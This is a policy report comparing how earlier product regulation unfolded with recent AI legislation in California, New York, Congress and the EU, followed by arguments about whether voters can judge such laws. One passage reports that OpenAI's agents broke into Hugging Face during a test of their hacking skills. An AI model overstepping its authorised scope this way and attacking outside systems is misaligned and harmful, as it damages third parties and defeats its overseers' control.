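*Electricity Generation and Health* (Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. Even if Chernobyl eventually kills 60,000 people, which is at the high end of the estimates, that would add only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour when averaged over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that reactors have produced worldwide.

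Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that coal plants and imports replaced most of the power lost in the shutdowns. This cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by dirtier air. Voters could not see these deaths the way they could see the Fukushima accident on television.

Opponents of nuclear power have better arguments than these figures suggest. Reactors may be so safe partly because a frightened public demanded strict rules. The people living near a plant also bear most of the risk of an accident, which an average death rate doesn't show. Opposition alone didn't stop the industry, either. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected. Two reactors completed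 in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. The case against closing a working, well-run plant while coal plants stay open is much stronger than the case for building a new one.

### Which conditions mattered?

| Condition | Drugs | Leaded petrol | Tobacco | CFCs | US privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Yes | Workers' deaths, decades earlier | No | Ozone hole | Scandals |
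| Split in the industry | Little | Carmakers against additive makers | Late | DuPont changed sides | Some |
| Available substitute | Older sedatives | Yes | Not for addicted smokers | At first only for sprays | Less profitable advertising |
| Independent science | Yes | Weak until the 1960s | From 1950 | From 1974 | Disputed |
| Courts | Minor role | Upheld the rules | Helped and hindered | A lawsuit pushed the EPA to act | Limited role |
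| Agency with authority | Since 1938 | Since 1970 | Only since 2009 | Since 1977 | Limited |

Tobacco control succeeded without a visible disaster, an easy substitute or, for most of the period, a federal agency with authority over the product, so none of these is necessary. The 1962 drug law passed without a serious split among drug companies, so a divided industry isn't necessary either. Only independent science was present in all four successes, and it seems close to necessary, because without it the public has little to rely on except the industry's own claims. Some public body also had to be able to impose and enforce a rule, but this could be a state government or a court.

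The other conditions mostly affected how quickly governments acted. The thalidomide disaster won support for a struggling bill, although Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that attention to a single harmful drug can hide older problems at its regulator. Splits between companies probably helped most with leaded petrol and CFCs, because they gave officials a powerful company on their side. Regulation can also lead companies to develop a substitute. DuPont had little reason to develop one for CFCs while it could keep selling them.

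Supporters of the inspection bill need independent scientific evidence to get it passed, but much of that evidence would come from the inspections themselves.

These cases can't show how often the public wins, since the four successes here are famous partly because they ended in regulation. Suppose 40 industries sell something harmful and the public defeats ten of them. If historians write books about nine of those ten and only three of the other 30, a reader will count nine victories in 12 cases and put the success rate at 75%, when it is 25%.

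### When is a late correction good enough?

| Case | Early warning | First lasting national rule | Delay | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1959 | 1962 | 3 years | Not for those injured |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973 | 51 years | No |
| Tobacco | 1950 | 1965 | 15 years | Partly, for people who quit |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (sprays), 1987 (treaty) | 4 and 13 years | Yes, over decades |

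These delays are clear only in hindsight, because officials also receive warnings about products that turn out to be harmless, and acting on every warning would have its own drawbacks. Each date also marks the first rule, even if it was weak. The 1965 tobacco rule, for example, required only a mild one-sentence warning on cigarette packets.

Whether the harm can be reversed matters as much as how long governments delay. Governments took 13 years to agree on a CFC treaty and were still in time, because the ozone layer can heal. New thalidomide injuries stopped within months of the drug's withdrawal, but nothing could restore the children's limbs. Lead causes "irreversible and untreatable damage", according to *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, so the ban protected later children but did not help those already exposed. McFarland and colleagues project that 43% of Americans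 alive in 2030 will have had too much lead in their blood as small children.

Tobacco is in between. Smokers can lower their risk by quitting, but *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* projects 13.2 million more American deaths from smoking between 2012 and 2100, even as the smoking rate falls below 5%.

AI products could fall anywhere in this range. An inspection law passed ten years late could still make a company switch off a dangerous model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

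## Who has prevailed in the making of AI law?

Lawmakers have been writing rules for frontier AI only since about 2023, so the record is much shorter than for lead or tobacco. But several bills have gone from first draft to signature or veto, and developers put many of their requests in public letters, so we can compare what voters wanted, what developers asked for and what became law.

### What voters tell pollsters

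Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in a February and March 2026 survey that 65% thought the government had done too little. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted more. The two pollsters asked different questions and got similar answers, so one slanted question can't explain the result.

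Support for a particular bill depends much more on the wording. Pollsters asked Californians several times in 2024 about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures. In July, the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found 59% in favour and 20% against. A month later, Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported 28% in favour and 46% against. His question included a warning that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", but no mention of any danger the bill was meant to prevent. The American Prospect, which calls this the Chamber poll, quotes a Democratic strategist who was surprised that only 46% opposed the bill when asked such a question.

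In September the institute wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. This time 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. A university poll reported by USC Today found 57% for and 15% against. So a majority probably supported the bill, but the joint poll shows how a campaign could have shrunk that majority. Supporters led by 54% to 28% when respondents compared the two sides' arguments, but by only 48% to 33% when they read which politicians, experts and groups were on each side.

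Voters' support for banning local data centres depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 57% preferred a ban to data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to data centres with safety rules. A legislator could cite the first figure as a demand for a ban, although many of those voters would have accepted safety rules instead.

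Voters may also favour an AI rule but choose candidates on other issues. Navigator found that AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy. In November, more than half of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but only 1% in Brent Buchanan's poll named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Even voters who care about AI may not know whom to choose. In an October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but few thought either party was better at handling it. A legislator who votes against a popular AI bill risks little at the next election if voters think her opponent would handle AI no better.

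Voters know little about the details, either. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* asked whether people trusted the government or the developer, Anthropic, more to decide whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

### California's first bill and its replacement

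SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, closely resembled the inspection bill this report uses as its example throughout. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee the rules.

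Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California AI bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle the national security questions that frontier models raised. It also warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

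Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected to a new state agency that would tell developers how to manage risks, and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Legislators then removed the agency and narrowed the powers to act before harm. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the result as about halfway between the original bill and its own suggested version, and said that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The public may not have wanted these changes. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* from that August found 65% in favour of the bill as written, though the institute wrote the question itself.

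The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He thought it could give the public "a false sense of security".

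Newsom's reasons differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted Washington to regulate frontier models, whereas Newsom wrote that California might well need to act alone. But he also noted in his message that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and CBS News reports that he had told a technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry". A governor who worries about losing an industry is responding to what Lindblom described, even if no lobbyist has raised the concern with him.

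Some of the opposition came from Newsom's own party. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill still had "substantial problems" after the amendments, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists false claims by opponents about which developers the bill covered and what its shutdown requirement meant. The veto alone doesn't show whether Newsom was persuaded, pressured or misled.

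Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 Wiener used their recommendations to write SB 53, which became law that September. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The law omits the earlier bill's mandatory audits, shutdown requirement, ban on releasing dangerous models and oversight board.

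SB 53 mainly holds developers to their own promises. A company can be fined for breaking its published plan, which gives it a reason to write a vague one. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The bill's sponsors described its demands as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". It is still an improvement on having no law. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that nothing prevented a developer from making misleading statements about its safety tests, and SB 53 lets the state punish that.

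The official list of SB 53's opponents includes trade associations such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), but no individual frontier developer. OpenAI made a narrower request in an August 2025 letter quoted by PYMNTS, proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which OpenAI had just announced it would sign. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED (2025). Legislators had made the last major amendments on 5 September, and the Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

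Two other California bills from 2025 covered outside checks, which SB 53 had left out. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers had more to gain from SB 813, because its early version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

### Attempts to override the states

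An industry that dislikes several state laws can ask Congress to override them all at once. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have banned state AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that voters in both parties opposed the ban, though the group that commissioned the poll was campaigning against the ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

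This was the clearest national success for majority opinion, but voters had powerful allies. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors wanted to keep their powers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ban. Senators also agreed less than the vote count suggests. Some who wanted to override state laws, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove the ban once it was going to fail anyway.

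President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Neither measure repeals a state law, and critics argue that neither could.

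But a threat can work without being legally sound. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. The governor had doubts about the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

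Congress also kept trying to block state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have blocked them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. In July, the two representatives behind the draft introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 already covers disclosure and incident reporting but not outside audits, which the bill would stop the state from adding.

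After the Democrats won both chambers in November, the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed that it override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author. By early December, Congress had passed neither version.

The industry has a reasonable argument for a single AI rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the association's count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and complying with dozens of different rules is hardest for small companies. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is less convincing, because it depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

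Most voters oppose blocking state AI laws with nothing to replace them, but many would accept a national law instead. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, half wanted to let states regulate AI only until Congress passed a law of its own, 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

### Weaker terms in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act lost much of its force after the legislature passed it. The version approved in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law drops the ban on risky releases, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and otherwise closely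 follows California's SB 53. It is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the agreed version, while asking for a federal law. Hochul and legislative leaders negotiated that version after the recorded votes, so New Yorkers who followed the June vote saw a considerably tougher bill than the law that takes effect in January 2027.

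There was a similar fight earlier over the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose models shouldn't count as high-risk in themselves, and in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral also wanted lighter rules. The final law kept binding duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

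In 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. Industry groups had asked for more time, but officials had a reason to delay even without lobbying, because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Job applicants will wait at least 16 months longer for these protections. In a 2025 survey for the European Commission, 84% of Europeans thought AI at work needed careful management.

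### What the 2026 incidents changed

Most Americans already wanted AI regulation before they learned of an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) appeared on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In that survey, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, and the same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

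The share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator. The attack may account for some of the rise, but those months also included the local fights over data centres and most of an election campaign.

The attack had a more visible effect on companies and officials. *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI suggested amending SB 53 and said it supported "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national one. By October, leaders of some frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In Congress, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to investigate incidents as they happen. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting, and Lau and colleagues also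 report that Democrats plan to examine how companies disclose such incidents. The change of majority would probably have brought some of this even without the attack.

The quickest official response was a voluntary White House accord, which Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the June poll, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, so the accord gave them the arrangement they liked less. It may still lead to useful audits, but opponents of a binding law can also cite it to argue that a law isn't needed.

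### Why would a company ask for rules?

Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's later proposals could be public-spirited, or the companies could be asking for rules that suit them. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents thought that regulations proposed by AI companies were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

One version of the suspicion, Stigler's, is that large developers want rules to keep out small ones. A critic quoted by Fortune made this argument about OpenAI's position in August 2026, saying the cost of extra staff, technology and internal policies could form a "moat" around established companies. A year earlier, when OpenAI was asking for fewer state rules, it had itself warned Newsom about burdens on small companies.

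The argument that regulation protects large AI companies from new rivals fits SB 53 only partly, because the law's heaviest duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A new rival would bear the cost of those duties only after passing that threshold. If compliance cost $6 million a year, a company with $600 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.06%. This gives the larger company a real advantage, but probably one too small to determine which companies survive in an industry where training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

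A simpler explanation is that companies favour rules they already follow. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the safety plans required by SB 1047 resembled those that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and complained that some competitors had none. The law would therefore have required few changes from Anthropic and more from rivals without such plans. OpenAI likewise asked that following the European code count as compliance in California. It was already promising to follow that code, so it would have avoided a second set of rules.

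The companies may still be sincere, since a developer that believes in safety testing would adopt it first and then want everyone else to do the same, which looks just like self-interest from outside. Their objections are more informative. Anthropic asked California to narrow pre-harm enforcement, which would have reduced the state's power over Anthropic itself. It argued that the science was too young for rigid rules, which may be true, but a company protecting its freedom would say the same. Support for a rule that burdened the company more than its rivals would be better evidence of public spirit. OpenAI's August 2026 letter in favour of a California bill on children's use of chatbots (OpenAI (2026)) doesn't settle the question either, since OpenAI said the bill built on measures it already supported through its own products.

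### Who got what

The salience ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the figures for public opinion come from polls of varying quality.

| Case | Public opinion | Industry positions | Salience | Outcome | What was weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | In favour, 62% to 25% in the jointly written poll | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic cautiously for | Medium | Vetoed, 2024 | State agency and early enforcement, before the veto |
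| California SB 53 | Majority had supported the stronger SB 1047 | Trade groups against; Anthropic for | Medium | Enacted, 2025 | No mandatory audits, shutdown rule or ban on risky releases |
| Ten-year ban on state laws | Against, in an opponent's poll | Many technology firms wanted one national standard; Anthropic against the ban | Medium | Removed from the budget bill, 99–1, 2025 | State powers survived |
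| Later preemption efforts | 16% would bar state rules | CCIA wants one national standard | Rising | No federal statute by early December 2026 | Colorado's law; Utah's bill died |
| New York RAISE Act | National majorities want more regulation | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version | Low during the final talks | Signed 2025, in force from 2027 | Fines and the ban on risky releases |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Europeans broadly favour careful management | OpenAI and Mistral wanted lighter rules | Low | Binding duties since 2025 | High-risk classification avoided |
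| EU Digital Omnibus | Same | Industry groups asked for more time | Low | High-risk rules delayed, 2026 | At least 16 months of protection |
| White House accord | 65% to 22% for required over voluntary review | Six companies signed | High | Voluntary commitments, 2026 | No legal enforcement |

Opponents rarely managed to block a law permanently. SB 1047 failed, but California passed a weaker law within a year. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's Fiefia plans to introduce his bill again. More often, opponents got laws weakened. California and New York both ended up with laws that require developers to disclose what they are doing but don't let the state stop the release of a model because it is too dangerous. In Europe, the main concession was a delay.

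The public did best when the industry needed a new law. Status quo bias worked against the ten-year ban because its supporters had to get it through the Senate. Opponents could also rally around a simple demand to remove it. Voters had much less effect on clauses about audits and fines. This roughly fits Culpepper's theory, but eight cases, several of them connected, can't confirm it.

The matches in the table also don't prove that companies caused these outcomes. If two companies take opposite sides on ten bills, one of them will match each outcome even if neither has any influence. Companies can also adjust their positions to fit the outcome they expect. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when the bill was close to passing, and supporting a bill that is about to become law can earn a company goodwill while giving up little.

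The changes to SB 1047 are stronger evidence of influence than the veto, because Anthropic asked for specific amendments and legislators then adopted many of them. But other critics also wanted a less rigid bill, and Wiener needed votes. Measuring Anthropic's own influence would require knowing which clauses he would have kept if the company had not asked for changes.

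## Would policy that followed the majority serve the public interest?

California and New York enacted weaker AI laws than most voters probably wanted. That is bad for the public only if the stronger laws would have worked well, and some scholars doubt that voters can judge whether they would. The economist Bryan Caplan (2012), in *Why Is Democracy Tolerable?*, welcomed Gilens's finding that American policy follows the rich. He thinks democracies have better policies than their voters' opinions would suggest, partly because of the influence of the rich.

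### Why voters stay uninformed

A citizen who studies the parties before voting gains nothing from the effort unless her vote decides the election. If the better party would be worth $10,000 to her and she has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote, her research is worth a tenth of a cent. Downs (1957) concluded in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* that most people sensibly rely on information they come across without effort, such as the news on the car radio. Economists call this rational ignorance, and it is another example of the free-rider problem.

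Downs also traced the power of money to ignorance. In his model, a government facing perfectly informed voters gives every citizen's preferences the same weight, because nobody can change anyone else's vote. When voters are unsure, people who can afford to supply them with selected facts can influence more votes than their own. Parties also need money to persuade voters, so they sell favours to get it. Donors are therefore unlikely to correct voters' ignorance unless the missing facts help them.

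### Can uninformed voters be right together?

The French mathematician Condorcet gave democrats some hope in 1785. Suppose 101 voters choose between two versions of the inspection bill, one of which is better by a standard they all accept. Each voter has a 55% chance of picking the better version, and nobody's mistake affects anyone else's. The chance that a majority picks it is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

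C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. The majority is right about 84% of the time. On average 55.55 voters get it right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct voters is at least roughly one standard deviation below average. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right 99.9% of the time.

This result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, also implies that a majority does worse than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

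The advantage of a large group also depends on voters making their mistakes independently. If all 101 voters follow one source that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right 55% of the time. If 21 voters copy that source and the other 80 decide for themselves, the majority is right only about 58% of the time. A broadcaster that is as accurate as the average voter can therefore still make the majority less reliable.

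According to a related argument, the "miracle of aggregation", a few informed voters are enough for the majority to choose well. Suppose 90% of voters choose at random and split evenly, while 80% of the informed remainder choose the better version, which then wins with 53% of the vote. If the uninformed instead lean 54 to 46 toward the worse version, the better one gets 49.4% and loses. The argument can therefore fail even when uninformed voters share only a mild bias.

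In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied fifty years of American polls and found that collective opinion was much steadier than individuals' answers. Pollsters had repeated over a thousand policy questions, and on more than half of them collective opinion did not change significantly. When it did change, it usually moved in an understandable direction after new events or information. This is good evidence that the public doesn't answer at random, but stable opinions can still be wrong.

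### Mistakes that lean one way

Caplan (2006) argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that voters do share biases. In one survey he cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of federal spending, while only 14% named Social Security, which is far larger.

Most policy questions are harder to check, so Caplan compared the public's answers with those of economists. Among the public, 47% said "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists said it wasn't a reason at all. The gap between the two groups shrank only slightly when he adjusted for income, job security and other personal differences, so economists' comfortable lives don't seem to explain it. His policy paper, also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, sorts the public's errors into four kinds: people underrate markets, underrate dealings with foreigners,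 value jobs above production, and think the economy is worse than it is.

Rational ignorance can't explain why people hold such views confidently. Caplan argues that they do so because false political beliefs are pleasant and do the believer almost no harm. Someone who underestimates the dangers of drinking may ruin his own life, but if he is wrong about immigration, he suffers only a tiny part of the harm.

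If Caplan is right, voters may overestimate how many jobs AI will destroy and support rules that prevent more good than harm. But his method depends on experts agreeing, and they disagree widely about how dangerous future AI models will be. Voters are also not always as confident as he suggests. In the Verasight survey, most had no opinion on whom to trust to judge a model's safety.

### Loyalty and luck

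Achen and Bartels (2016) argue in *Democracy for Realists* that people mostly vote according to their social identities and party loyalties, then adopt opinions to match, so voters may not be judging policy at all. More knowledge doesn't necessarily help. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports their finding that Republicans who knew more about politics were wrong about the budget deficit more often, which Achen attributes to their knowing the party line better. *The Group Foundations of Democratic Political Behavior* offers a kinder view of group politics, but points out that such politics depends on people identifying a shared grievance that politics might solve. Workers who oppose the use of hiring software because their union does may be following a group that understands their interests.

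So far, majorities in both American parties want more AI regulation, so party loyalty can't fully explain that preference. If the parties later take opposite sides, polls may become a weaker measure of what people think about AI itself.

Voters could still do well without understanding policy if they rewarded officials for good results and punished them for bad ones. To do this, they have to distinguish an official's performance from luck. Achen and Bartels tested whether voters do so by studying the shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, which left resorts with 75% of their rooms empty. President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote that autumn fell by about 3 percentage points in the four affected counties compared with the rest of the state.

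The shark attack example is weak evidence. *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (Fowler and Hall, 2016) examined every fatal attack in the United States over 140 years and found no systematic effect on elections. It also found "significant" differences between coastal and inland counties in 27% of comparisons that had nothing to do with sharks. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* estimates that if sharks had no influence, there would still be about a 32% chance of seeing an effect as large as the one in New Jersey, rather than the 1% that Achen and Bartels reported.

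In reply, Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, said they had never expected ordinary shark attacks to matter, but that the 1916 attacks ruined a tourist season and people explicitly blamed Wilson. Achen and Bartels also cited their evidence, which Fowler and Hall had not addressed, that voters often punished presidents for droughts and floods across the twentieth century. Researchers were still arguing about the shark attacks in 2026.

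Even if the 1916 shark attacks didn't lose Wilson any votes, rare disasters are a problem for voters who judge officials by results. Suppose an AI accident has a 2% chance of happening each year without inspections. An official who cancels them will get through a four-year term without an accident about 92% of the time. Voters will see money saved and no harm done, while an official who pays for inspections gets no credit for accidents that didn't happen.

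Giving officials longer terms can help with such problems. Achen and Bartels describe how American mayors in the 1950s and 1960s decided whether to support adding fluoride to drinking water, which many residents feared without good reason. Mayors with longer terms were more willing to support it, though the size of the difference is uncertain because the sample included only 11 mayors with one-year terms. Longer terms gave mayors more freedom to use their own judgement, which is different from having to please a donor.

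### Giving the informed more say

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues for giving power to voters who know more. He compares voters to a jury that convicts someone after ignoring the evidence. Enforcing that verdict would be unjust, he argues, even if it happened to be correct, because the defendant has a right to a competent decision. Voters also impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent voters. He suggests that an exam in basic social science and facts about the candidates could exclude the least competent. Such a system is called epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Milder versions give everyone a vote and educated people an extra one.

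Brennan accepts that knowing more doesn't by itself entitle anyone to rule. He claims only that incompetence can disqualify people. The philosopher David Estlund objects that reasonable people will never agree on what counts as incompetence. Those who pass an exam might also share a prejudice that it doesn't detect. If most were well paid and worked in offices, they might know more economics than other voters and still misjudge what AI would do to warehouse workers. Brennan concedes that restricting the vote may be unjust too, but thinks it less unjust than letting incompetent people vote. He also expects it to produce better policy, though he admits that nobody knows for sure.

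The exam would create a new target for lobbying, because whoever chose the questions could affect who governed. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* raises a different concern about excluding people, arguing that they don't have to be the best judges of their own interests to deserve a part in discussions about them.

Rule by donors wouldn't satisfy Brennan's principle either. Donors don't have to pass an exam, and people can make a fortune in property or inherit one without understanding AI. Caplan argues in *Affluence, Erudition, and Influence* (Bet On It) that differences of opinion between income groups are usually differences in education. But when Gilens compared the two, he found that American policy followed income more than education, so it wasn't simply following the better informed.

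Donors who understand AI may have money at stake. Courts can dismiss a biased juror, however clever, and they hear expert witnesses hired by one side without letting them vote on the verdict. A legislature could likewise hear from AI developers without letting them decide policy.

Technology entrepreneurs also differ from the public in their politics. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed them for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* and found that they tended to favour redistributing income but oppose regulating business. Good Authority reports that 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democratic citizens. Broockman told Stanford GSB that self-interest explained at least some of their politics, though their values mattered too. Giving entrepreneurs more weight in policy would therefore bring in their values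 and interests along with their knowledge.

### What different people notice

Excluding less informed people can also remove information. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large, varied group can solve problems better than a small group of experts, because the experts tend to think alike. If three engineers each find the same 60% of the faults in a hiring program, together they still find only 60%. If a recruiter, a union official and a disabled applicant each independently find 40%, together they find about 78% (1 − 0.6³).

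Landemore relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content and can't support such broad claims. Its conditions are demanding, because everyone must recognise a better solution when someone proposes it. Landemore's argument is therefore stronger for citizens who discuss a bill together than for millions who vote without hearing what the others noticed.

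### An equal say, whatever the result

Some philosophers think that people are owed an equal vote even if someone else would decide better. Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that each person's interests deserve equal consideration, and that no adults are so clearly better qualified that the rest should hand over power to them. Thomas Christiano pointed out in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about what is fair and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. He argued that someone who imposes her view on others, however sincerely, treats their judgement as worth less than hers, and that an equal say lets everyone see that the system treats them as equals.

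Brennan would answer that a vote also gives power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power. Estlund points out that a coin toss would be as fair as a vote, but it would ignore people's judgement, and Christiano wants everyone's judgement to count.

On this view, a donor who blocks a popular but useless AI law wrongs the voters even if they end up better off. That doesn't make the law wise, and Christiano doesn't think a majority may therefore do anything it likes. A majority that took away other citizens' votes or basic liberties would destroy the equality that justified its power.

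### Facts and values in an AI law

Voters don't need to be equally good at every part of a decision. Suppose six months of testing would delay a medical AI system that could save 200 lives in that time, but would lower the chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people from 1% to 0.7%. The testing would then prevent 300 deaths on average, while the delay could lead to 200.

Whether testing reduces the risk by 0.3 percentage points or by 0.1 is a technical question. At 0.1, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents, so a majority that guessed wrong could defeat its own purpose. But technical knowledge is not enough to settle whether 200 identifiable patients should die to reduce a small risk to everyone else, or how to divide the gains if AI makes shareholders richer and puts translators out of work.

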